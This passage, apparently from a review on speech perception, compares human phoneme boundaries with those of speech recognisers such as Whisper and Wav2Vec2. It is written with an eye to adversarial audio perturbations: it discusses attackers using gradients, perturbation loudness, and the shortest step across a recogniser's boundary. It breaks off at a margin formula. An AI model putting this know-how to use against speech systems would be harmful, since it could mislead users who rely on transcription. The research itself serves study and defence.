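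Speaking rate matters for any distinction that depends on time. The formants glide quickly at the start of /ba/ and more slowly at the start of /wa/. Miller and Liberman (1979), in *Some effects of later-occurring information on the perception of stop consonant and semivowel*, made four /ba/–/wa/ continua, each with a different syllable length. When the vowel was longer, the glide also had to be longer before listeners heard /wa/. The vowel comes after the glide, so listeners were using later sound to interpret earlier sound. Lengthening the syllable by adding a final /d/ instead moved the boundary towards shorter glides. Miller and Liberman explain that listeners judge how fast the speaker is talking, and that a longer vowel suggests slower speech while an extra consonant suggests faster speech.

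### Changing the vowel by changing the timing

In March 2026, Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues deliberately used timing to change which of two vowels people heard (*Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*). They worked mainly with "peel" and "pill". The vowel of "peel" is usually longer, but native English speakers tell the two vowels apart mostly by their formants.

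The researchers made a vowel halfway between those of "peel" and "pill" by choosing the sound for which Whisper, a speech recogniser, gave the two words the most nearly equal probabilities. They put the resulting word at the end of "I heard them say", cut the recording into 13 windows of 100 ms, and randomly stretched or compressed each window. Listeners heard 250 such versions and chose "peel" or "pill" each time. Averaging the versions that led to each answer showed when a slower or faster passage had affected the choice.

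Slower speech between about 800 and 300 ms before the word made people answer "pill", presumably because the vowel seemed short by comparison. Slower speech in the last 100 to 200 ms before the word had the opposite effect. The researchers tested each window separately without correcting for the number of tests, so the effect in any single window could be due to chance. But native speakers of English, French, Mandarin and Japanese all showed a similar pattern, which makes the overall result convincing.

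The next experiment used vowels that weren't deliberately ambiguous. The researchers sped up or slowed down the lead-in and did the reverse to the final word, at 11 strengths. At normal speed, 25 native French speakers identified "peel" correctly 76.8% of the time. With a faster lead-in and a word stretched to twice its length, they got 98.4%. With the opposite changes they got 43.2%, so more than half of their answers were "pill". Since the word also changed length, these figures don't measure the effect of context alone. Smaller groups of Mandarin and Japanese speakers showed similar trends.

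For 25 native English speakers, the same changes made no difference to "peel", "pill" or "full", which they identified almost perfectly. The changes did help with "fool", because the synthesiser had accidentally produced it with unclear formants. Listeners recognised it 32% of the time at normal speed and 66.4% with a faster lead-in and a stretched word. Another group of native speakers also became sensitive to timing when the researchers added distortion, echo and crowd noise to "peel" and "pill". People seem to use timing when the cue they normally rely on is poor.

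Finally, the researchers built a speech synthesiser that slowed down only around words with the longer vowel of a pair, and tested it on 56 native French speakers. In sentences with one such word, the listeners' error rate on that word fell from 60.2% to 29.5%. The same changes barely reduced Whisper's errors.

The researchers say that listeners were unaware of the help, but they base this on ratings of how easy the speech was to understand. Nobody asked listeners whether they could hear a change in timing. Listeners gave higher ratings to a version that slowed every target word, even though slowing the words with the shorter vowel led to more mistakes on them. So people were poor judges of what helped them. They may still easily notice a word stretched to 1.6 times its length, and only a comparison with the unaltered sentence could show that they don't.

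### What the listener has just heard

After hearing a clear /ba/ over and over, listeners label fewer sounds on a continuum from /ba/ to /pa/ as /ba/ than they did before. Eimas and Corbit demonstrated this effect, called selective adaptation, in 1973. The boundary moves towards the repeated sound, so a syllable that used to be a borderline /ba/ now sounds like /pa/.

Listeners can also learn from a speaker's odd pronunciations, and this moves the boundary the other way. Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2003) replaced the last sound of certain Dutch words with one halfway between /f/ and /s/. Listeners who heard it only in words that should end in /f/ afterwards labelled more of an /f/–/s/ continuum as /f/, while those who heard it only in words that should end in /s/ labelled more of it as /s/. The same sound produced no such shift at the end of nonsense words, which gave no clue to what the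 speaker had meant.

A second of speech may be enough to recalibrate a listener's phoneme boundary. Lüttke, Ekman and colleagues (2016), in *McGurk illusion recalibrates subsequent auditory perception*, used an illusion in which the sound "aba", played over a video of someone saying "aga", is heard as "ada". When the next trial was "aba" without moving lips, listeners heard "ada" 29% of the time, compared with 16% after other trials. Selective adaptation can't explain the difference, because hearing an ordinary "aba" beforehand did not make "ada" more common. However, the researchers had picked the 27 participants from a group of 55 for their susceptibility to the illusion.

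### Whose boundary, and in which sentence

Suppose again that a perturbation has the same effect as adding 10 ms of VOT, and that an attacker applies it to a /b/ at 10 ms. For an English speaker with a boundary at 25 ms and a slope of 0.3, the share of /p/ answers rises from 1% to 18%. For a Spanish speaker with the same slope and a boundary at 14 ms, it rises from 23% to 86%. The attack would seem to mostly preserve the phoneme if it were tested only on the English speaker, though the Spanish speaker would usually hear /p/.

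Averaging over listeners can also make a syllable look ambiguous when each of them hears it clearly. The two Spanish speakers with boundaries at −15 and 22 ms would disagree almost completely about a syllable at 5 ms, which the first would call /p/ and the second /b/, so their pooled answers would split evenly. An experimenter testing whether a perturbed sound is ambiguous to people therefore has to find each listener's own boundary.

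The experimenter also has to measure the phoneme boundary in the sentence that the attacker used. A boundary measured with isolated syllables leaves out the influence of the word, the neighbouring sounds and the speaking rate. It could also miss part of the attack, because a perturbation usually covers the whole recording and might change how people hear a consonant by altering the sounds around it. Hearing fifty clear examples of "beach" in a row will also shift a listener's boundary, so the experimenter needs to mix the perturbed and original recordings together.

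A context that has no effect on how listeners hear the original recording may still affect how they hear the perturbed one. Native English speakers ignored the timing of the sentence when the vowels were clear and relied on it when they weren't. Similarly, a perturbation that made a consonant slightly less distinct could lead listeners to rely more on the rest of the sentence. They might then hear the same altered sound as "beach" in one sentence and "peach" in another.

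## Noise that changes the phoneme a listener hears

Noise can make a clearly spoken /b/ sound like a /d/. White noise, a steady hiss, has the same energy at every frequency on average, but any short sample has slightly more energy at some moments and frequencies than at others. These chance patterns can make people more likely to hear one phoneme than another. To find out which patterns favour which phoneme, researchers play people thousands of samples and compare each sample with the phoneme the listener reported.

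### Building a classification image

Ahumada and Lovell introduced the method in 1971 to study how people detect a tone in noise. It produces a classification image, a map of the times and frequencies at which extra noise makes a particular answer more likely. In *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* (2013), Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues adapted the method to phonemes.

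The researchers started with recordings of a woman saying /aba/ and /ada/. Both recordings began with the same /a/, so they differed only in the second syllable. On each trial, a computer picked one of the two and added a fresh sample of white noise, and the listener pressed a button for /aba/ or /ada/. The computer saved the noise and the answer. Three French speakers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, each completed 10,000 trials.

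The noise had to be loud enough to cause mistakes but not so loud that people were only guessing. The computer kept adjusting the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) so that each listener was right about 75% of the time. The SNR compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB they are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The experiment allowed SNRs between −20 and 0 dB.

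For the analysis, Varnet and colleagues divided the first 340 ms of each noise sample into 30 slices of time and 46 bands of frequency. This gave 1,380 small regions, and they calculated the energy of the noise in each. Their model relates these energies, x₁ to x₁₃₈₀, to the listener's answer:

P(/ada/) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃₈₀x₁₃₈₀)))

This is the same logistic curve as in the identification function, but with noise energy in place of voice onset time. s has one value for trials with /aba/ and another for trials with /ada/. Each w is the weight of one region. Extra noise in that region makes the answer /ada/ more likely if w is positive and /aba/ more likely if w is negative. Together, the weights form the classification image.

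Suppose a listener who hears /ada/ in average noise gets it right 75% of the time. If the energies are measured from their averages, s is ln 3, or about 1.1. A noise sample whose weighted energies add up to −1.1 will make the listener equally likely to answer /ada/ or /aba/, and one whose weighted energies add up to −2.2 will make them answer /aba/ 75% of the time.

With so many weights, an ordinary fit would pick up many accidental patterns. Varnet and colleagues therefore penalised large differences between the weights of neighbouring regions, and chose the strength of the penalty by checking how well the model predicted answers left out of the fit. They also shuffled the answers 500 times and refitted the model each time to see how large a weight could get by chance.

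The strongest weights were on the second formant, whose glide also separated /b/ from /d/ in the 1957 experiment by Liberman and colleagues. People were more likely to answer /ada/ when there was extra noise near 2,000 Hz during the glide, and /aba/ when the extra noise was near 1,500 Hz. This is probably because noise just above the formant makes it sound higher than it is, and noise just below makes it sound lower. Noise at the end of the first /a/ had a similar effect, even though that vowel was identical in the two recordings.

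These effects are tendencies across thousands of trials. For one listener, a version of the model given the noise but not the identity of the recording correctly predicted at best about 53% of new answers. Few individual samples of white noise would reliably change what that person heard.

### More listeners and other recordings

Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2015), in *A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception*, repeated the method with 16 French speakers who had no background in phonetics. They heard recordings of a man saying /alda/, /alga/, /arda/ and /arga/, all perfectly intelligible without noise. Each listener answered "da" or "ga", again 10,000 times. This time the computer's target was 79% correct answers. The average SNR was −11.8 dB, which means the noise had about 15 times the power of the speech. In 90% of trials, the SNR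 was between −14.6 and −8.0 dB.

All 16 maps had a similar pattern around the start of the second and third formants of the final syllable. In /ga/, these formants start close together, near 2,000 Hz. Extra noise there made people answer "ga", while noise just above or below made them answer "da". The agreement between listeners is good evidence that the first study's result wasn't limited to two researchers who knew what to expect.

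The listeners also answered "ga" more often after "ar" (61%) than after "al" (50%), the opposite of what Mann found with synthetic syllables. Varnet and colleagues suggest that their recording of "arga" was more distinct than their "arda" and so was easier to recognize in noise. The details of a classification image probably depend on the recordings too.

Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet (2025), in *FastACI*, tested this dependence by having one person do the /aba/–/ada/ task with three pairs of recordings from different speakers. The start of the second formant mattered most in all three, but the weaker cues varied. For example, the listener used the end of the first vowel only with the 2013 recordings, even though it carried no information there. Osses and colleagues think people listen for cues they expect from ordinary speech, in which a vowel already contains traces of the next consonant,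 and keep doing so throughout the experiment.

FastACI is a free software toolbox for running such experiments. It stores the random seed behind each noise sample and can regenerate the exact sound from it. In one study with 49 sets of 4,000 samples, this reduced storage from 5.35 gigabytes to less than 1.5 megabytes. It also means researchers can take a sample that changed one person's answer and play it to someone else. The toolbox can replace the human listener with a computer model of hearing and analyse the model's answers in the same way.

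Osses and colleagues also compared types of noise, using data from 12 people who each did 4,000 trials with each type. The fitted maps predicted new answers 8.1 percentage points better than chance with white noise, and 13.3 points better with "bump" noise, which has the same average spectrum but larger random swings in level. About 1,200 trials with bump noise gave as clear a map as 4,000 with white noise. Two noises with the same average spectrum can therefore differ in how systematically they mislead people, because the timing of the energy also matters.

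### Words that many people mishear in the same way

In a two-choice task, someone who presses the button for /ada/ may have heard a /d/ or may have been guessing. The evidence that noise changed what people heard is more convincing if they can give any answer and several of them independently report the same wrong word.

*Discovering consistent word confusions in noise* (Cooke, 2009) tested how often noise makes listeners hear the same wrong word. Ten native speakers of British English listened to 2,400 recordings of short words, each mixed with one of 12 kinds of background sound, and typed what they heard. For 161 recordings, or 6.7%, at least six of the ten typed the same wrong word. All ten agreed on the wrong word for about nine recordings, including "big" heard as "fig" and "veil" heard as "fail". Nine of the ten heard "peak" as "beak", a change from /p/ to /b/. These rates are probably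 higher than for everyday speech, because Cooke chose words with many similar-sounding neighbours and noise levels that tended to cause errors.

Cooke then altered the 161 recordings to find out what had caused the mistakes. When nine listeners heard the words without noise, they still misidentified 10% of them, so the pronunciation contributed to those mistakes. To test whether the noise had caused the rest by covering up part of the word, Cooke resynthesised only the parts of each word that should have remained audible. Listeners reported the original mistake just 24% of the time, so losing part of the word was rarely enough to explain the error.

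In many of the other cases, people seem to have built the wrong word partly out of the noise. In one recording, listeners heard "wall" as "small" against a babble of voices. When they heard only the audible parts of the word, they tended to hear "mall", so the /s/ had apparently come from one of the other voices. Moving the word slightly relative to the babble made the mistake much less common. In some other recordings, a shift of 20 ms changed what most people heard. But about half of all the mistakes survived even a shift of 160 ms, so not every mishearing depends on such precise timing.

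Marxer, Barker and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger search in *A corpus of noise-induced word misperceptions for English*. They played noisy words more than 300,000 times to 212 people, and found 3,207 combinations of word and noise for which at least six listeners, out of at most 15, gave the same wrong answer. During the search, they generated new combinations and dropped those that seemed unlikely to cause a consistent mistake. Because of this selection, the corpus shows that many such combinations exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

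*Language effects in noise-induced word misperceptions* (Garcia Lecumberri, Barker and colleagues, 2016) compares these mistakes with a similar Spanish collection. In both languages, about 40% of the mistakes replaced, added or removed a single phoneme, as when "toll" became "tall" or "pleasant" became "peasant". In English, 88% of these single-phoneme changes involved consonants. Some of the words people heard had nothing in common with the word spoken, as when "pool" became "design", and these mistakes are of little use for studying phoneme boundaries.

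Listeners' knowledge of words also affects what they hear. In *Lexical frequency effects in English and Spanish word misperceptions*, Cooke, Garcia Lecumberri and colleagues (2019) found that the words people wrongly reported were, on average, about two and a half times as common in the language as the words actually spoken. This bias toward common words was much smaller when the background noise was a babble of voices. One explanation is that babble contains real speech sounds, which limit the words that would fit. For instance, when listeners heard "wife" as "twice", the babble contained a /t/ and an /s/ at the right moments.

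### Clips that different people hear as different words

Changes other than added noise can also make people hear a different word. In 2018, a recording of the word "laurel" became famous because about half of the people who played it heard "yanny". Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant (2021) estimated in *Beyond Laurel/Yanny* how many other English words can have this effect. They only slowed the recordings down, without adding noise.

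Their candidates were the 10,000 most common English words, each spoken by 16 synthetic voices. Testing all 160,000 clips on people would have been impractical, so they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sound into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They treated these numbers as coordinates and assumed that clips with similar coordinates sound similar to people. As a clip is slowed from full speed to 0.6 times that speed, its coordinates trace a path. They scored each clip by dividing the length of this path by the straight-line distance between its ends, on the theory that a clip with a winding path is more likely to sound like something else at some speed in that range.

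The researchers randomly drew 200 clips, favouring those with high scores, and tested them on 574 native English speakers in the United States. Each person heard 25 clips at one of three speeds and typed the word they heard. This gave about 72 answers per clip. The researchers then listened to the most promising clips themselves, chose 11, and collected more answers for these and for 18 words from earlier work. "Settle" was one of the successes:

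| Speed | Heard "settle" | Heard "civil" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 48% |

After correcting for favouring high-scoring clips, Chandra and colleagues estimated that more than 2% of common English words have such a clip in at least one of the 16 voices. They call this a conservative lower bound, because they didn't follow up all 200 clips and may have missed some that work. But the estimate depends on only 11 words, which they picked by ear. The share of individual clips that work could also be much lower, because a word counts if a clip works in just one of the 16 voices.

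These pooled percentages don't show whether each person clearly hears one word or everyone is unsure. Chandra and colleagues favour the first explanation for the "laurel" clip. They say that as the sound changes, almost everyone switches abruptly from one word to the other, though at slightly different points. If that is also true of their new clips, some clearly spoken words lie close to a boundary with a word that doesn't seem very similar. However, a word at 0.6 times its normal speed lasts two-thirds longer, which most people would surely notice.

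### How this noise compares with adversarial perturbations

The noise in these experiments was far louder than in a typical subtle attack. The table gives average levels for three of the experimental conditions, along with the faint *TransferBreaker* perturbation described earlier.

| Sound added to the speech | SNR (dB) | Power relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| White noise, "da" or "ga" task | −11.8 | 15 times |
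| Steady noise, English corpus | −5.5 | 3.5 times |
| Four-voice babble, English corpus | −1.2 | 1.3 times |
| *TransferBreaker* perturbation | about 27 | 1/500 |

This fits other evidence that phoneme categories are robust. In *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the "cocktail party"*, Bidelman, Bernard and Skubic (2025) summarise their earlier experiments as showing that the categories weaken only when the noise is more powerful than the speech. *TransferBreaker* is faint, but some other attacks add noise as obvious as that of a café.

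Researchers found the two kinds of noise in different ways, so the table does not show that people are thousands of times harder to fool. An attacker with access to a recogniser can calculate its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the audio alters the scores fastest. Chandra and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with a human listener. Experimenters have to play people random samples until one works.

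As a rough calculation, suppose that a decision depends on a weighted sum of the 16,000 numbers in a one-second clip. A perturbation proportional to the weights changes the sum as much as its energy allows. Random noise with the same energy is spread over all 16,000 dimensions, and typically changes the sum by only 1/√16,000, or about 1/126, as much. To have the same effect, the noise would need about 126 times the amplitude, which is 16,000 times the power, or 42 dB more. The gap between the first and last rows of the table is 39 dB. Neither people nor recognisers make decisions this simply, so the close match means little. But a gap of this size could arise even if people were just as easy to fool as recognisers.

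A classification image is a crude substitute for the missing gradient, because it shows how the listener's answers change with the energy in each region. In principle, researchers could use it to design a quieter noise that pushes people from /b/ to /d/. But the map is very coarse, and estimating its 1,380 smoothed weights for one person and one pair of recordings takes thousands of answers. A recogniser's gradient covers every number in the clip and takes a single calculation.

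The two kinds of noise may also differ in where their energy falls. People are sensitive to small regions around the formants at the start of the consonant, but a machine doing the same task may not be. In the 2013 study, Varnet and colleagues also tested a simple program that gave most weight to the regions where the recordings of /aba/ and /ada/ differed most in power. The program relied mainly on the start of the first formant, so its classification image was very different from the human ones. Noise that misled the program would often have had little effect on the people.

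That program was much simpler than a modern recogniser. None of these listening experiments included an adversarial perturbation, so they can't show whether attacks tend to put energy in the regions that affect what people hear. Comparing average spectra wouldn't answer that question either, because a 20 ms shift can cause or remove a mishearing without changing the spectrum. Matched noise is still a useful control, but a perturbation could affect people more than matched noise does simply because its energy arrives at a critical moment.

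A more direct comparison would test people and machines on the same sounds. The *English Consistent Confusion Corpus* is free to download and includes the speech and noise recordings behind each mishearing, so anyone can run a recogniser on them. Given the recording of "pleasant" that people misheard as "peasant", a recogniser might make the same error, but if it outputs "pleasant", the recording is the reverse of an adversarial example, since people get it wrong and the machine gets it right.

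## Where speech recognisers place the same phoneme boundaries

Researchers find a recogniser's boundary on a continuum by feeding it each step and locating the point where its scores for the two competing outputs cross. These scores are used in place of the proportion of a listener's answers that go to each phoneme. A recogniser normally gives the same scores each time it receives the same recording, so one pass is enough. But each continuum therefore gives only one result, which may partly reflect peculiarities of that recording. Researchers can address this by making more continua from other voices.

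### Between /l/ and /r/

*Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, 2024) repeated Massaro and Cohen's experiment on /l/ and /r/ with a recogniser called Wav2Vec2. Wav2Vec2 summarises the sound every 20 ms as a list of numbers. Twelve further layers revise each summary using the rest of the recording, and a final step turns each one into a probability for every letter.

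The researchers blended synthetic recordings of two nonsense syllables, "lih" and "rih", in 11 steps numbered from 0 (/l/) to 10 (/r/), for both a male and a female voice. At each step, they recorded the highest probabilities that L and R reached during the consonant. L was more probable at the /l/ end and R at the /r/ end, with a single crossover at about step 5. Putting a /t/ in front moved the crossover to step 4, and putting an /s/ in front moved it to step 6. The boundary for Massaro and Cohen's listeners had shifted in the same directions.

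The study had no listeners of its own, so the comparison is with people in an older experiment, who heard a different synthesiser and a different vowel. Each step in the study is a tenth of the way between two particular recordings and has no equivalent in the older experiment. If people hearing the study's audio would switch from "lih" to "rih" at step 3 or step 7, the study could not have detected the mismatch between human and machine boundaries. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the direction of the context effect than for the position of the boundary.

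At some steps near the middle, neither L nor R was the most probable character. The researchers ignored the most probable character and compared only L with R, to imitate a forced choice. That is fair when the human listeners had only two buttons. But a working recogniser's output would probably change from L to some other character before changing to R. It would then have two decision boundaries, one on either side of the point where L and R are equally probable.

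De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also looked for the boundary inside the network. They compared a layer's summary of a sound X with its summaries of the clear /l/ and the clear /r/ at the ends of the continuum:

similarity to /r/ = 1 − D(X, R) / (D(X, R) + D(X, L))

D is the distance between two summaries. The score is 0 when X is the clear /l/ and 1 when X is the clear /r/, so it must cross 0.5 somewhere between them. A crossing alone is therefore not evidence of categories. Where the crossing falls and how abruptly the score rises matter more. In the last layer, the crossing was again at step 5. The influence of the preceding consonant first appeared around the fourth layer. This influence was weaker in a version of the network trained only on untranscribed speech, and absent in one trained on non-speech sounds.

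### Tones and voice onset time

Mandarin distinguishes words by pitch as well as by consonants and vowels. The syllable "ba" means "father" with a pitch that falls from high, and "to take" with a low pitch. Which tone listeners hear depends partly on the tone before it. They hear an in-between pitch as the low tone more often after a syllable that ends high, and as the falling tone more often after one that ends low. When they hear the syllable on its own, their answers fall between those for the two contexts.

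*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) compares these human results with those from two versions of Wav2Vec2. One was trained only on untranscribed Mandarin speech, and the other was then also trained to transcribe it. The researchers made about 13,700 continua of 14 steps each from recordings of 40 speakers, so their findings don't depend on one voice.

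The similarity score showed no human-like shift at any layer of the first version. The second version showed a small shift, but it grouped the preceding tones differently from the way listeners do. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the tone from each layer. These came closer to the human pattern when given two syllables. When given one, they never produced the usual S-shaped curve, and with the transcribing version they mostly labelled the tone "falling" regardless of pitch. Kirby and colleagues acknowledge that some of this failure may come from the method, because the classifiers learned from syllables in whole sentences and then had to label isolated syllables.

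In a bachelor's thesis, *Ganong-like lexical effects and categorical bias in neural ASR*, Dawid (2026) tested Wav2Vec2 on VOT, the measure behind many of the human results. Dawid edited recordings of "dash", "tash", "task" and "dask" to vary VOT in 11 steps from 0 to 90 ms, with the vowel's pitch and the strength of the puff of air changing in proportion. Ganong's listeners heard /d/ more often where it made a word. Dawid found a modest shift of that kind in the model's last layer and the opposite shift in the layer before it, which together are close to a null result.

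In Dawid's clearer result, the similarity score changed more steeply in OpenAI's Whisper than in a version of Wav2Vec2 trained without transcripts. Whisper learned from transcripts throughout, so the difference could come from the training or the design. Dawid also averaged a longer stretch of audio as the VOT increased, which may account for part of the change along the continuum. The scores come from inner layers and Dawid tested no listeners, so they don't show at how many milliseconds Whisper starts to print "task" or whether people would agree.

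### Using Whisper to find an ambiguous vowel

The most direct comparison was a by-product of choosing test vowels. For an early round of the timing experiments with "peel" and "pill", *Mmm whatcha say?* (Tuttösí, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) used Whisper to find vowels that would be ambiguous to people.

They started from a "peel" whose two lowest formants were near 306 and 2,441 Hz and a "pill" whose formants were near 477 and 1,565 Hz. Then they made the vowels more alike in steps of 10 Hz. They had modified Whisper to show the log-probability of each word, which is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the word. At each step they computed the difference

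|log p("peel") − log p("pill")|

and they kept the vowel that made it smallest, which is the one nearest to Whisper's decision boundary. The researchers did the same for the French words "poule" (chicken) and "pull" (sweater), whose vowels differ mainly in the second formant.

The English vowel the researchers kept had formants near 437 and 1,723 Hz. It is halfway between "peel" and "pill" by Whisper's scores, but about four-fifths of the way to "pill" in frequency. This is possibly because the researchers made it from the recording of "peel", whose other features may still have raised Whisper's score for that word. A recogniser that chose the midpoint in hertz would have picked another vowel, so people had a real chance to disagree with Whisper.

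Groups of 25 people then heard 250 versions each, either as a word alone or at the end of a sentence. If these listeners had the same boundary as Whisper, every share would be near 50%.

| Listeners | "peel", word alone | "peel", in a sentence | "poule", word alone | "poule", in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 52% | 59% | 64% | 59% |
| French speakers | 54% | 54% | 70% | 67% |

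The shares for "peel" were close to even. The French vowel worked less well, particularly with native French speakers, who answered "poule" 70% of the time when they heard the word alone.

A logistic identification function shows roughly how large these misses are. A sound with a share of P lies ln(P/(1 − P))/k from the boundary, and the share rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of 4.39/k. A share of 52% therefore puts the vowel about 2% of that distance from the boundary. The worst case, a share of 70%, puts it about 19% away, which is still well inside the range where listeners waver.

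The table probably overstates somewhat how closely Whisper's boundaries match people's. The researchers randomly changed the pitch and speed of the recording on every trial, which makes answers more mixed and pulls the shares towards 50%. Nobody heard only the exact sound that Whisper had scored as a tie. The shares are also averaged over listeners, so they may hide differences between individual listeners' boundaries. The comparison covers only two pairs of vowels.

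Recognisers may agree with people because they use some of the same acoustic cues. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) traces which parts of the audio most affect a modern recogniser's output. It reports that the recogniser relies on the first two formants for vowels, as people do, and on peaks in the spectrum for hissing consonants and the release of stops. The pattern was weaker for sounds with less distinctive spectra, including stops made with the lips, such as /b/ and /p/.

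In their 2026 experiments, Tuttösí and colleagues also tested the effect of timing by running Whisper on sentences they had slowed around certain words to help French listeners. Whisper got 21.4% of the target words wrong at the baseline speed and 16.4% wrong when the whole sentence was slower, but slowing only around the longer vowels hardly helped. At the baseline speed, 29% of Whisper's errors were words outside the pair, such as "peak" for "peel", and this rose to between 68% and 77% with the three kinds of slowing. Changing the duration seems to push these words across boundaries that the "peel"–"pill" continuum doesn't cover.

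The researchers conclude that recognisers do not use duration as humans do, but the humans in their comparison were French speakers. Native English speakers also ignored duration when the vowels were clear, so Whisper may resemble them more than it resembles French speakers in this respect.

### Which differences are hard to hear

Researchers can give a network an ABX test without having it label anything. They run sounds A, B and X through the network and check whether its internal representation of X is closer to that of A or B.

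In *The Perceptimatic English Benchmark for Speech Perception Models*, Millet and Dunbar (2020) gave 91 American listeners such a test, using English and French sounds cut from recordings of people reading aloud. DeepSpeech, a standard recogniser at the time, made few errors on the same task, but its results correlated poorly with the listeners'. It was more specialised for English phonemes than the English speakers were. A recogniser can evidently match or beat people's accuracy while making errors on different pairs.

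Newer networks have given mixed results. Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with 386 English and French speakers on about 6,000 ABX trials, and found that the models and the listeners both did better with the language they had learned. But Millet and Dunbar (2022), in *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?*, concluded that Wav2Vec2 treats speech sounds much the same whichever language it was trained on. They also found that networks trained without labels captured the finer details of human perception, while recognisers trained on phoneme labels better captured the broad effects of a listener's native language.

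In *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities*, Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues used Hindi and English and found an overall effect of the training language in Wav2Vec2, but no resemblance to people on finer contrasts. This matters for anyone studying a single boundary, because an average over hundreds of pairs can resemble human perception even when the network handles /b/ and /p/ quite differently from a listener.

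The recogniser that compares most favourably with human listeners is PARROT, which was designed to model human hearing. Elbanna reports in *A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reproduces Signatures of Human Speech Perception* that PARROT confuses phonemes in much the same patterns as people do. Versions that could use the sound both before and after a phoneme came closest to the human answers. PARROT's input imitates the signal from the inner ear, so the result may not hold for recognisers with other inputs.

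In quick speech, "green park" can sound like "greem park", because the /n/ takes on the lip position of the /p/. According to *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024), both Wav2Vec2 and people are more likely to recover the intended consonant when the next sound could have caused the change. However, the meaning of the sentence affects people and the network differently.

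People and recognisers also respond differently to a missing phoneme. When a burst of noise replaces a phoneme, listeners tend to hear the phoneme anyway, but they don't when silence replaces it. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, tested Wav2Vec2 and a large version of Whisper with words like "abdominal", and measured how well the networks' layers still represented the missing consonant. Noise in the gap disturbed that representation more than silence did. This measure differs from asking people what they heard, but the result suggests that noise which helps a listener fill in a word can hinder a recogniser.

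### Retraining a network on an odd pronunciation

Scharenborg, Tiesmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Phoneme Category Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether a neural network adjusts to an odd pronunciation as listeners do. They trained a network on about 64 hours of Dutch speech, then retrained copies of it on 200 words from a human experiment. A sound between /l/ and /r/ replaced every final /l/ for one copy, as in "appel" (apple), and every final /r/ for another, as in "wekker" (alarm clock). A third copy got only natural words.

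The natural-words copy labelled the ambiguous sound /l/ 47% of the time and /r/ 9% of the time. Most of its other labels were silence or a vowel. The copy trained with the sound in place of /l/ labelled it /l/ 82% of the time, and the copy trained with it in place of /r/ labelled it /r/ 89% of the time.

The network changed in the same direction as human listeners do, but through a cruder process. The researchers trained it on the words 50 times with the correct labels, then tested it on those same words. The copy that learned the ambiguous sound as /l/ could no longer recognise a natural /l/ and usually labelled it as a vowel. The study also used a single ambiguous sound instead of a continuum, so it could not show how far the boundary had moved.

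Scharenborg and colleagues argue that the retraining moved the sounds closer together inside the network as well as changing the final decision. They divided the ambiguous sound's distance from /l/ by its distance from /r/. In the output layer, this ratio was 0.93 for the natural-words copy and 2.28 for the copy that learned /r/, which supports their claim. The ratio for the copy that learned /l/ should have been below 0.93, but it was 0.96.

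A recogniser with fixed settings does not retrain on each recording it receives, so its phoneme boundary, unlike a listener's, stays the same during an experiment.

### Models that answer questions about sound

Wav2Vec2 dates from 2020 and Whisper from 2022. Speech language models, which take audio and answer questions about it in text, are newer. Two groups compared them with people in 2026.

Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models*, tested models on ten illusions, including one in which listeners hear a phoneme that noise has replaced. Their index is the share of a model's answers that match the human illusion minus the share that match the physical sound. People score 1 by definition, and random guessing scores 0. The best model averaged 0.455, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.200. The human data are rather thin, as they come from 20 listeners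 who all had absolute pitch.

Rewording the question changed a model's score by as much as 0.6, more than most of the differences between models. If someone played such a model a continuum from "beach" to "peach" and asked which word each sound was, the boundary might move with the wording too. Keeping one wording throughout would be safer, as would reading the probabilities of the two words where the system allows it.

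Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, asked eight models how round or pointed 536 invented words sounded. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47, compared with a maximum of about 0.84 given how consistent the human ratings were. Neither group used a phoneme continuum, so their results can't show where these models would switch from one word to the other.

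### One line through the space

Speech recognisers and human listeners partly agree along the dimensions that phoneticians vary. They agree best on vowel formants, where a point that Whisper scored as a tie also divided listeners, though less evenly in French. Wav2Vec2 switches from /l/ to /r/ once, and the preceding consonant moves the switch in the same direction as it does for humans. The evidence for tones and for the effect of word knowledge is much weaker. None of these studies measures a recogniser's boundary between /b/ and /p/ in milliseconds of VOT and then tests listeners on the same recordings.

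An experiment that varies only VOT, pitch or formants can't show how a recogniser responds to other features, so even perfect agreement with listeners on a continuum would leave most of the recogniser's decision boundary unexamined. For example, a listener might hear "peach" whenever the VOT is above 25 ms, while a recogniser outputs "peach" whenever VOT + 5y is above 25, where y is a feature of the recording that the listener doesn't use. If y is zero at every step of the continuum, both boundaries fall at 25 ms. But the recogniser would output "peach" for a recording with a VOT of 0 ms and a y of 6, which the listener would clearly hear as "beach".

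## How an adversarial perturbation crosses a recogniser's boundary

The recogniser that outputs "peach" whenever VOT + 5y is above 25 relies partly on y, a feature that listeners don't use. An attacker who starts from a clear "beach", with a VOT of 0 ms and a y of 0, can reach the boundary by adding 25 ms of VOT or by adding 5 to y. The smallest change that reaches it combines the two but is nearly all y.

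### The shortest step to the boundary

The margin of a recording x is the recogniser's score for the correct output minus its score for the strongest rival:

m(x) = score of "beach" − score of "peach"

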